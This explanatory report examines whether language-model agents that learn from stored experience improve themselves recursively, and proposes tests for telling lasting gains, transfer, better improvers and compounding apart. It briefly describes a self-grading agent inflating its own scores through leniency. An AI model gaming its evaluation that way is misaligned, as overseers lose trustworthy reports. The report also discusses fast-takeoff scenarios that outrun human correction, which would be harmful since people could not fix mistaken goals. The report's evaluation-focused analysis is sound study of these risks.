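# Do Language-Model Agents That Learn from Their Own Experience Improve Themselves Recursively, and How Can It Be Measured?

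## Experience-learning agents and recursive self-improvement: the background

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves its own ability to make further improvements. For decades the term appeared mainly in theoretical work and in arguments about the future. In 2026 researchers and companies applied it widely to working software, much of it built on language models that record their past attempts at tasks and use those records to do better on later ones. It matters whether such software improves itself recursively or merely learns, because recursive improvement is the mechanism behind the best-known forecasts of a very rapid rise in machine intelligence.

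### Agents that learn from their own work

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A language-model agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, receive the results and continue. For example, it can open a web page, run a command, read the error message and try something else. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: the prompts (written instructions), the tools, the memory, and the control code that determines what the model receives next. A trajectory is the record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results during one attempt at a task.

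The model inside such an agent is often frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the agent learns. Any learning then has to happen in the harness, most simply in the memory, which is text or code the agent saves and can load into later tasks.

Suppose an office assistant of this kind is asked to book a restaurant table for six. It opens the restaurant's website, enters the party size and gets an error. It tries a later hour, then another day, gets the same error each time, and reports that the restaurant is full. The office manager marks the task as failed. The harness gives the trajectory back to the model, with an instruction to work out what went wrong and write down a lesson. The model writes: "This form rejects parties larger than four on any date. Use the group-bookings page." A week later someone wants a table for eight. The harness loads the note into the prompt, the agent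 goes straight to the group-bookings page, and the booking goes through.

The only difference between the failure and the success was two sentences; the model's weights did not change. The improver is the part of the system that turns experience into a change, in this case the model together with its instruction to write a lesson. The evaluator is whatever decides whether an attempt was good, in this case the office manager. Other agents store whole procedures or programs for reuse (skills), rewrite their own harness, or train new weights, but they all need an improver and an evaluator.

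### Where the idea of recursive self-improvement comes from

"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers on recursive self-improvement often leave out this condition, which is quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

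Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, but his argument depends on the assumption that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this the proportionality thesis. If each generation's gain were instead only half the previous one, the total gain would never exceed twice the first.

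Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, put the idea into the form that most later writers use. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI built to gain most of its intelligence by improving itself. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), his proposal was distinctive because it defined recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks.

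*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the distinction with two tasks. A capable AI asked to write a chess program applies what it knows and remains the same AI afterwards. If it is instead asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and it runs on the older algorithm itself, it can install the new one and do all its later work, including the next redesign, with a better memory. Yudkowsky compares the two cases to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 in total after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, while an owner who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. The total return $y$ after time $t$ follows $y = mt$ in the first case and $dy/dt = my$ in the second, where $m$ is the rate. Yudkowsky adds that nobody should expect to describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations, which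 only illustrate what changes when output feeds back into input.

Feedback of this kind can also stop almost immediately. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. When it is applied to its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler has no new ways of speeding up code, so a second pass gains little. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives illustrative figures of perhaps a 20% improvement from the first pass, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more. Yudkowsky's other example is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked by rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the ones it used for revising. The revised rules worked noticeably better and produced a few further revisions, but then progress stopped.

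The compiler's speed-up is a one-off gain, meaning that it does not lead to further improvements. Gains compound when each improvement makes the next one larger or faster. Yampolskiy reserves the term RSI for a system that "gets better at getting better". A system that buys more memory chips does not qualify, because it has more resources but is no better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

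The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took a more mathematical route and asked what a program would need in order to rewrite itself and be certain that the rewrite helped. The answer, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out in full, is a machine that starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary, probably mediocre program for the task at hand. The other searches for mathematical proofs. The starting code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal. Typically the goal is the expected sum of future rewards,

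$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher works through pairs of one candidate rewrite and one proof, looking for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would also mean continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now is better than that too. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms, the resources and the initial way of searching.

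Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and a real one must also ignore those whose proofs are too long to find. Builders of practical systems rely on test results instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and takes its name from Schmidhuber's design, keeps or discards changes according to scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Zhang and colleagues describe the same shift from proof to statistical evidence across the field. A benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's proof would cover all the expected consequences of a rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites, as far as the axioms describe the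 world.

### Takeoff and its speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky expected a "hard" takeoff, lasting weeks or hours and starting in one place, while the economist Robin Hanson expected many improvements to accumulate slowly, without a sharp break. RSI is central to this dispute because compounding improvements could shorten takeoff drastically, while a series of one-off gains would not.

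Speed matters for safety because noticing a problem and correcting it takes time. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) introduces the subject with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Once the reaction sustained itself, its intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The intensity had grown about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings, with time to read the instruments throughout. The growth was slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If each generation of neutrons had grown by the same factor without the late ones, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken less than 1.5 seconds. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the reactor proves nothing about AI, but the point about time still applies. Safety tests take days or weeks,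 laws take years, and a test describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. The same work also sketches a gradual scenario in which AI speeds up the world economy bit by bit, and the disruption is unprecedented but slow enough to give people "some chance to react".

A fast takeoff could turn out well or badly, and in Yudkowsky's view the outcome depends on the AI's goals. A fast takeoff removes the opportunity to find out that those goals are wrong and fix them.

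### Why a rising score does not settle the question

Suppose the booking assistant collects a hundred notes over three months, and its success rate rises from 40% to 70%. It has clearly learned, but the same frozen model wrote the hundredth note from the same instruction as the first, and nothing so far suggests that the hundredth was any better. Once the notes cover the common pitfalls on restaurant websites, the success rate will level off. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky calls this non-recursive optimization, in which one component optimizes another.

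Suppose a second assistant's success rate also goes from 40 to 70. Partway through, it finds that its early notes were too narrow, each about a single restaurant, so it rewrites its own instruction for writing lessons to make them cover whole types of booking form. Each failure now yields a more useful note than before. This assistant has improved its own method of improving, at least once and at least slightly, but a chart of its success rate could look identical to the first assistant's.

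Inspecting the design doesn't fully settle the matter either. The first assistant's notes go into the prompt of the same model that writes them, so a general enough note ("check whether the error depends on the date before blaming the date") could make the model better at diagnosing its next failure. That would be a small recursive effect in a system that wasn't designed to produce one. Finding out whether the effect occurs, and whether it is large enough to matter, requires testing.

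A frozen model with a growing memory also resembles Yudkowsky's picture of human history, in which brains stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years while knowledge built on knowledge at a roughly exponential pace. Yudkowsky refused to call this recursive self-improvement, arguing that inventing science is different from rewriting the brain that invents it. Hanson replied that almost anything new can look familiar or unprecedented, depending on the abstraction one chooses, and that the real question is which abstraction fits. The same question applies to agents that learn through memory. Even under Yudkowsky's strict definition, a fixed mind can achieve a lot by accumulating knowledge, so this kind of learning can be important without being recursive.

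Zhang and colleagues judged, on the evidence up to July 2026, that virtually all current agents improve at tasks within a fixed framework, and that no deployed system had convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risk, allows the recursion to run through a wider system of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, even if no single program rewrites itself. But it keeps the core requirement that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

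### How the term spread in 2026

Much of the public attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI) followed a report by the AI company Anthropic on its own engineering. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by May, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. Each engineer contributed eight times as many lines as in early 2023. Anthropic suggested that the trend pointed toward AI systems that design and refine themselves, though it thought humans would most likely remain in control of model research. OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. Some observers were unconvinced. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, pointed to bottlenecks in data and computing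 power, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw a mixture of marketing and sincere belief. The code figures measure how much of the work AI does, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a growing AI share does not by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement.

Researchers took up the term at the same time. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, held a 2026 workshop on it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind RSI claims, cites at least six preprints from September and October with RSI in their titles, including one about electrocardiograms. *CARE* (2026) applies the phrase to customer-service agents. The term's meaning had also broadened. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found "self-improvement" used for everything from a model revising a single answer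 to systems that conduct AI research on their own. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) says that, for software agents, the term now covers loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen. The paper uses the term this way for its own system and disclaims any improvement of the improvement process itself. A paper can therefore report "recursive self-improvement" without claiming the kind that worried Good and Yudkowsky.

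The general press later covered self-improving AI too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites a September news story about an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning against self-improving AI, and an October profile of a startup devoted to building it.

Developers need to know which kind of improvement their agent shows, because an agent that keeps learning after release may gain abilities that its pre-release safety tests did not cover. Outside testers often receive a chart showing improvement and a label for it, and have to work out whether the chart supports the label. Governments face larger stakes and have mostly second-hand evidence. Anthropic's report revived the idea of a temporary global pause in AI research, which DeepLearning.AI's article called a bad idea. A government considering a pause would want to know whether improvement is compounding or merely continuing.

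An evaluator first has to establish which claim is being tested, what the agent can change, and how well it would have done without learning. The evaluator can then test whether the gain carries over to new tasks, whether it continues over many rounds, whether the improver itself has got better, and whether the score accurately reflects the agent's ability. Those results are needed before the evaluator can say what the agent implies about takeoff. Safety tests must be repeated as the agent learns.

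## Deciding which claim is being tested

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced that AIDE², its system for automating AI research, had improved itself recursively. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an article by a consultancy that builds AI agents, says both that "an AI system can improve its own improvement machinery" and that "each generation improved the product, not yet the process". Both statements are partly right. AIDE² rewrote the code of a research agent whose job is to improve other code, so that agent is a kind of improvement machinery. But a different agent, built by Weco's engineers, did all the rewriting in the main run and did not change. Whether AIDE² "improves itself recursively" depends on which agent the question is about, so an evaluator has to split the question into claims that a test could refute one at a time.

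### Four claims

Let $A_t$ be the agent after $t$ rounds of learning and $E_t$ the experience it collects in the next round. The improver $I$ uses both to produce a new agent, $A_{t+1} = I(A_t, E_t)$. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) splits the process similarly. In one phase, the agent runs and produces a learning signal, and in the other, an update rule uses that signal to change the agent's weights or harness. Let $P_D(A)$ be the average performance of agent $A$ on a set of tasks $D$.

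The weakest claim is that the gain lasts beyond the task that produced it. If $D$ is a set of familiar tasks and both agents start each one afresh, the claim is

$$P_D(A_{t+1}) > P_D(A_t).$$

In his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Phil Schmid reserves the term "self-improvement" for changes, such as a recorded skill, that alter the system used for future tasks. He calls it iteration when a chatbot fixes its own bug at the third attempt, because the next user gets the same chatbot as before. The claim of self-improvement is refuted if an agent restarted with its stored notes or code does no better than it does without them. Changes also differ in how long they last. Chen, Wang and Qu, whose July survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* covers 1,250 papers, point out that a revised answer is lost when the episode ends and an update to the weights during use lasts for a session, while changes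 to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

A lasting gain may still be useless anywhere else. The transfer claim uses a set $H$ of held-out tasks, which played no part in making or choosing the change:

$$P_H(A_{t+1}) > P_H(A_t).$$

If an agent's score on $D$ rises while its score on $H$ stays flat, the claim that its learning transfers to $H$ is false. The claim has to specify $H$, because a booking assistant might apply what it learned to a new restaurant but not to a hotel. The evidence for transfer is also weaker when the practice is aimed at the test tasks. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores unfamiliar software, writes what it learns into memory, and then raises its partial-credit score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 from 71.97% to 78.98%. The part of the system that sets the practice exercises consults the target task. The result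 is therefore good evidence that the memory lasts and helps, but much weaker evidence that the system would improve on tasks that were not used to design the practice.

So far the improver could be the same program from start to finish. To claim that the agent has become better at improving itself, let the improver change as well, and write $I_t$ for the improver after $t$ rounds. Then take one starting agent $A$, let an improver learn on a fixed budget of fresh tasks, and measure what it adds:

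$$G(I) = P_H(I(A,E)) - P_H(A).$$

The claim is that the updated improver produces a larger gain than the original, or $G(I_t) > G(I_0)$. Equal gains refute it. Both improvers must start from the same agent. Comparing the agent's gain in its tenth round with its gain in the first would not be a fair test, because the easy failures are usually gone by the tenth round and even a much better improver has less to work on. The review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a comparison of the right form. A system called SpecRSI trained its improver, and on the same starting material the updated version gained 6.9 percentage points, while the original gained 5.7.

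Compounding is a stronger claim. Let $g_t = P_H(A_{t+1}) - P_H(A_t)$ be the agent's gain in round $t$. Compounding requires that $g_{t+1} > g_t$ for round after round at constant effort, and that the growth come from the improver. The claim fails if gains shrink at constant effort, or if they grow just as fast with the improver frozen at $I_0$. Gains can grow without a better improver. On single tasks, Zhu, Fan and colleagues saw sudden jumps once the memory covered a task's last critical requirement. The curve turned upward because the missing piece arrived late, and an unchanged improver could have supplied it.

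An agent can get better at improving itself every round and still gain less from each round than from the last. People often treat a better improver and compounding as the same thing. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement, for example, says that an agent that can improve its ability to self-improve gets exponentially more out of each step than out of the one before. But suppose an agent gains 10 points in its first round, on a scale with no ceiling. Its improver gets 10% better every round, but the remaining improvements get harder to find, so an unchanged improver would gain 20% less each round. Each gain is then $1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$ times the previous one. The gains run 10, 8.8, 7.7 and so on, and their total approaches about 83. With an unchanged improver, they would run 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total would approach 50. For the gains to grow, the improver would have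 to get more than 25% better per round.

The stronger of the four claims also don't require the weaker ones. For example, an assistant that rewrites its instruction for writing lessons may have a better improver before its task score changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that the agent with the highest score today may not be the one whose later versions turn out strongest.

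### How the published schemes divide the ground

Weco published its own four-level scheme on 10 July 2026, four days before it announced the AIDE² result. iCompaas' *RSI Lab*, an interactive site about self-improving systems, quotes the levels. At Level 0, "Delegation", an autonomous system runs the whole research loop on itself but makes slower progress than human researchers would. At Level 1, "Net Positive", it improves itself more efficiently than people improve the same system by hand. A Level 1 result needs a fair human baseline, fixed budgets, sustained improvement over several steps and generality across benchmarks. At Level 2, "Ignition", the system "improves its own ability to improve itself". At Level 3, "Inflection", the feedback overcomes diminishing returns and progress accelerates on a fixed amount of effort.

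Ignition is the claim about the improver, and Inflection is the claim about compounding. The ladder is most useful for keeping these two apart, since the example with the factor of 0.88 has ignition without inflection. Net Positive covers lasting gains and transfer but adds a comparison with human engineers, which none of the four claims contains. That comparison matters for whether automated research will outpace human research. Because of it, a system at a lower level can have better evidence of a changed improver than one at a higher level. Weco rates Hyperagents, a system in which the part that modifies the agent can itself be modified, as probably Level 0. Yet *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that on a task of designing rewards for a four-legged robot, Hyperagents reached 0.372 when its improver could change and 0.213 when it could not. Weco places AIDE² at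 Level 1, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its own ignition test of that system as inconclusive.

Chen, Wang and Qu divide the field by the type of evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI changes the system together with "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", and has no fixed external anchor. They find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they reviewed study the bounded kind. The division is sensible for safety, since a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" is especially hard to supervise. As a test of recursion, however, it combines two properties that can occur separately, changing the machinery of improvement and lacking a fixed external evaluator. Hyperagents modifies its machinery of improvement while outside benchmarks still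 score it, so it fits neither description well.

Generalized Agent Iteration, a framework for classifying such systems, separates whether the improver is part of the agent from whether the standard is grounded outside the agent. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for running self-improvement experiments, makes the choice of improver a setting. In its "Self" configuration, each new version of the agent generates the next update, while in its "Teacher" configuration, a fixed outside improver generates every update. Using the "Self" configuration shows only that the improver can change. Showing that it improves still requires comparing $G(I_t)$ with $G(I_0)$.

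The question about the standard applies to all four claims, because each compares values of $P$, and those values aren't comparable if the standard changes between measurements. If an agent grades its own work and becomes more lenient, its scores will rise even if its work doesn't improve. Evaluators can let the agent revise its internal tests as long as they score every version of the agent with one test of their own that it can't alter.

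Other surveys come closer to the claim about the improver. The defining question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is produced. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots and other embodied systems, uses "self-evolution" for changes that a system generates from experience and keeps, and reserves "RSI" for cases where the improver itself is revised. A revised improver may be worse than the original, so meeting this definition is not enough to establish the claim. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes changes to one answer, to a component that the agent reuses, and to the mechanism that generates later changes.

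| Claim | Weco's levels | *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu) | *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain lasts | Assumed throughout | Not required for bounded self-refinement, which includes revising one answer | Self-evolution |
| It carries over to new tasks | One criterion for Net Positive | Not part of the division | Not part of the definition |
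| The improver is better | Ignition | Open-ended RSI, if the fixed outside standard goes too | RSI, which requires a revised improver |
| The gains compound | Inflection | Not required | Not required |

In a September survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues draw conclusions that fit these rows. They find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but that the studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues also warn that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement, a point central to a dispute over the name.

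### Who may call it recursive

Four systems from 2026 keep their language model frozen and learn through memory or other parts of the harness. Their papers all call this "recursive", but they don't all use the word in the same sense.

RSIAgent applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to a practice loop. A curriculum agent proposes exercises, an actor attempts them and updates the memory, and a verifier checks the outcome. The results inform the next exercises. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Before the final evaluation, the memory is also frozen and the curriculum agent is switched off.

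The agent in *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns the rules of unfamiliar games. It keeps a rulebook in plain language and translates it into code that predicts what each action will do. The paper defines "model-based recursive self-improvement" as a process in which the agent revises its rulebook and code, uses them to plan and explore, and then revises them again using the evidence it finds. Only the rulebook and code change. The language model's parameters stay the same, as does the rule for accepting a revision, which requires the model to judge the code faithful to the rulebook and the code to reproduce every observation so far. The agent cleared all 25 public games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with 44% of the actions that humans needed. This shows that it learns game rules very well, but not whether it learned the last game's rules any more efficiently than the first's.

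Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit list of fixed parts in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. Their system, Recuris, changes its stored skills, the format in which it tracks progress, the policy for when to consult a skill, and the checks that decide whether a goal is complete. A separate "Meta-Agent" diagnoses failures and writes the patches. The Meta-Agent, the language model, the tools, the patching procedure, the gate that admits or rejects patches, and the rest of the harness all stay fixed. Yu, Wu and colleagues therefore call the loop "bounded" and locate the recursion in the memory layer alone.

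Recursa, built at Alibaba and tested on legal research, makes the largest claim of the four. The same model solves tasks and, in a separate "learner" role, revises the instructions, skills and memory. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, write that each round changes how the model acts as both solver and learner. They keep the harness and the models fixed and leave learning them to future work.

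There is a decent case for this usage. In ordinary computing, a process that takes its own output as input is recursive, and all four loops do that. The usage also follows the field, since the ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement listed learning from experience among its subjects. The papers are open about what stays fixed, and they qualify their claims with words like "bounded" and "model-based". The best argument is that a stricter definition would exclude every real system. According to iCompaas, "Every real RSI system is a frozen substrate with an optimizer inside it", and the only engineering question is where to draw the line. Even SpecRSI, which trains its improver, does so by an outer rule that never changes.

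Critics can still object that the loose definition covers nearly everything. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the system acts on what it has learned so far, its actions determine what data it sees, and the data shape the next update. Zhao, Yu and colleagues' definition differs mainly in requiring an explicit model of the world. If such a loop is enough, game-playing programs have been improving themselves recursively for decades without a takeoff. Schmid's definition excludes such cases by requiring a persistent change that improves both future performance and the ability to produce further improvements.

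For judging takeoff, the critics have the stronger argument. The forecasts that made the term important depend on an improver that gets better. If the term also covers fixed improvers, it can't separate the systems that bear on those forecasts from the ones that don't. In AIDE², for example, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues define RSI as a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. A loop can meet this definition even if the editor never changes, because only the agent being edited has to change. A paper isn't wrong to use the term broadly, but the evaluator should ignore its title and look for the list of fixed parts.

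### When the memory is part of the improver

The critics' position has a weak spot, which is that a list of fixed parts can mislead. Suppose the improver consists of unchanging code $F$ and whatever it reads from memory $m_t$, so that

$$I_t(A, E) = F(A, E;\, m_t).$$

When the memory changes, $I_t$ changes, even though $F$ stays the same. The booking assistant's general note about diagnosing errors would be an example. If the assistant's later diagnoses get better, the improver has improved in the sense the critics asked for.

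Although *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* defines recursive self-improvement strictly, it assigns a component to the learner or the improver according to how the component is used. It therefore counts "meta-memory", memory that serves the process of improvement, as part of the improver. Text can even take over the role of code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classifies MetaSkill-Evolve as a system that improves the improvement process. MetaSkill-Evolve does this by revising a "meta-skill", a stored skill that controls how it improves its other skills. A rule that counted only edits to code would miss these revisions.

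So the reply is logically sound, but it is still an empirical question for each system whether the improver reads the changing memory and whether reading it makes the improver better at improving.

Recursa has the strongest case for saying that its learners read what earlier learning produced. They record how the learning itself went, for instance which edits conflicted and where two learners investigated the same failure, and the harness loads those reflections when a learner next starts work. In RSIAgent, the curriculum agent uses the accumulated memory to choose the next exercise. MEMENTO 3's update rule takes the current rulebook as an input. The route is less direct in Recuris, where a fixed Meta-Agent reads the current memory and the record of a failed run, and the memory shapes that record. The quality of the record clearly matters, since Yu, Wu and colleagues found that the responsible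 component could be identified 64.8% of the time from the structured record and 13.0% from the outcome alone. But they didn't compare an early memory with a late one, so their result shows how the improver could get better, not that it did.

An agent can also read what it has stored without getting better at improving itself, because most of what these agents store is about the task. The booking assistant's note about the group-bookings page, for example, won't help it write a better note. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies a related assumption in earlier self-modifying agents, that the tasks used to score the agent draw on the same skills as self-improvement. An agent that gets better at programming may well get better at rewriting its own program. There is much less reason to expect this from an agent that has learned which contract clauses count as a "no-shop" covenant (a promise not to look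 for another buyer). Weco couldn't show the effect even for research agents, whose task is about as close to self-improvement as a task can be.

Recursa's results don't settle whether the agent gets better at learning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met every criterion on 55% of held-out legal tasks, up from 30%, which supports lasting gains and transfer. But this comparison measures how well the agent solves tasks, not whether its learning improves. The method provides for five rounds of components, yet the headline results come from the second round with DeepSeek and the first with Qwen3.8-Flash. If each round's reflections had made the next round's learning much better, we might expect later rounds to score highest. That they didn't is only weak evidence against recursive improvement, because later rounds also have fewer easy failures to fix.

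A direct test would start two learners with the same instructions and skills and give them the same new tasks and budget. One would keep its accumulated reflections about learning, and the other would start with none. If the solvers they produce score equally well on held-out tasks, Recursa has learned a great deal about law but has not measurably improved at learning. If the learner with the reflections produces the better solver, its improver got better without any change to its code, and critics should accept calling the improvement recursive.

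## Listing what the agent can change and what stays fixed

The test proposed for Recursa changes only the agent's reflections about learning and keeps its other parts fixed. To design a similar test for any agent, an evaluator needs a complete list of the agent's parts and what changes each one. The learning loop is a good place to start, because every change an agent makes from its own experience passes through it.

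### One lesson on its way through the loop

An agent that learns through memory attempts a task, receives an evaluation of the attempt, extracts a lesson from the trajectory, stores the lesson, retrieves it for a later task and acts again. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from a map website that includes all of these steps. The agent runs on GPT-4, takes tasks one at a time, and starts with a memory that covers only basic actions such as clicking and typing.

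Suppose the first task is to show the Louvre on the map. The harness sends the model a text version of the page. The model types "Louvre" into the search box, clicks the search button, clicks the first result and stops. The harness records each page, piece of reasoning and action along the way, and this record is the trajectory. A separate call to a language model then reads the task and the trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded, and nobody checks that decision.

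The attempt passes, so the harness returns the trajectory to the model and instructs it to extract routines that other tasks could reuse, replacing specific names with placeholders. The model writes a workflow called "find a place by its name", with a placeholder instead of "Louvre". The harness adds the workflow to the memory and includes it in the prompt for every later task on the map website.

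In a later task, the agent has to find the zip code of a museum. It follows the stored steps to find the museum, then opens its details and reads the code. This attempt also passes, and the model extracts a longer workflow from it, "get the zip code of a place", which begins with the steps of the shorter one.

Wang, Mao and colleagues call this a snowball effect, and one lesson does build on another. But as with the booking assistant's notes, only the collection of lessons has grown.

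Mistakes build up in the same way. If the first search result had been a souvenir shop near the Louvre, and the judging model had missed the error, the agent would have stored a routine that opens the first result without checking its name. Every later workflow built on that routine would have had the same fault.

### How the designs differ at each step

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong after a failure and read it when it tried again. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the game Minecraft and kept its lessons as executable code in a growing library of skills. It also chose its own next tasks, using a record of what it could already do. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, note that Voyager did better choosing its own tasks than following a curriculum designed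 by experts, but that people had fixed its method of acquiring skills.

Later designs work out each step of the loop in more detail. Agent Workflow Memory keeps routines like the one for finding a place. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general strategies. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, which maintains a long "playbook" of tips. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) returns to a library of skills that contain code. All four keep the language model frozen.

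The judging step determines which attempts the agent can learn from. Agent Workflow Memory uses only attempts that the judge passes. ReasoningBank also uses failures, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, adding failures raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to Agent Workflow Memory, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because a workflow is a set of steps for the agent to repeat, and repeating steps from a failed attempt can lead to another failure.

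The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. ReasoningBank's judge, also a language model, agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time, and success rates were similar with simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate. ACE can use signals from the environment, such as whether the agent's code ran. Memento-Skills gives its judge the correct answer to each question. This makes the lessons reliable, but the system can learn this way only from questions that someone has already answered.

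A stored lesson can be a few words or a small program. Each ReasoningBank item has a title, a one-sentence description and a paragraph or so of advice. Each item in ACE's playbook holds one strategy, concept or common mistake. A skill in Memento-Skills is a folder with a description, prompts and code, so the agent can run part of the lesson.

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank store lessons by adding new items to the old ones. Some earlier systems instead asked the model to rewrite the whole memory after each task, which can make the agent less accurate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues recorded an example on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as a 122-token summary, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored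 with no learned memory.

ACE avoids this by never rewriting the whole playbook. One call to the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes small edits, which ordinary code then merges into the playbook. Each playbook item has counters for how often it helped or misled, and the system removes near-duplicates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in all three roles, so no stronger model was teaching a weaker one.

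Retrieval determines which lessons reach the model. Agent Workflow Memory keeps a separate collection for each website and loads the whole collection. ACE puts its whole playbook in the prompt and relies on the model to identify what is relevant. ReasoningBank retrieves lessons from past tasks that resemble the new one. But two tasks can share most of their words and still need different skills, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict which skill would work. Its first choice was correct for 60% of 140 synthetic requests, compared with 54% for a standard similarity search and 32% for keyword matching.

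Memento-Skills also has the most elaborate response to failure. After a wrong answer, the system stores a general tip, and a language model reads the trajectory and the judge's explanation to identify the skill most responsible. If that skill has been used enough times and its success rate has fallen below a threshold, the system writes a new skill or restructures the old one; otherwise, it patches the skill. It then generates a test case, runs the changed skill on it, and restores the old version if the test fails. Finally, the agent tries the question again.

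Zhou and colleagues started the library with five basic skills, such as web search. After the agent had learned from 788 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, the library held 235 skills. The success rate on those training questions rose from 30.8% in the first round to 54.5% in the fourth. The agent was retrying questions after a judge with access to the correct answers had marked its earlier answers wrong, so this rise is weak evidence that it would do better on new questions.

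On 342 new questions, the full system scored 38.7%, while a version that could retrieve and run skills but never rewrite or add any scored 17.9%. The 116.2% improvement in the paper's abstract compares these two versions, not the same agent before and after learning. The full system scored 30.8% in its first round, which suggests it may have started well above 17.9%, although that round used different questions.

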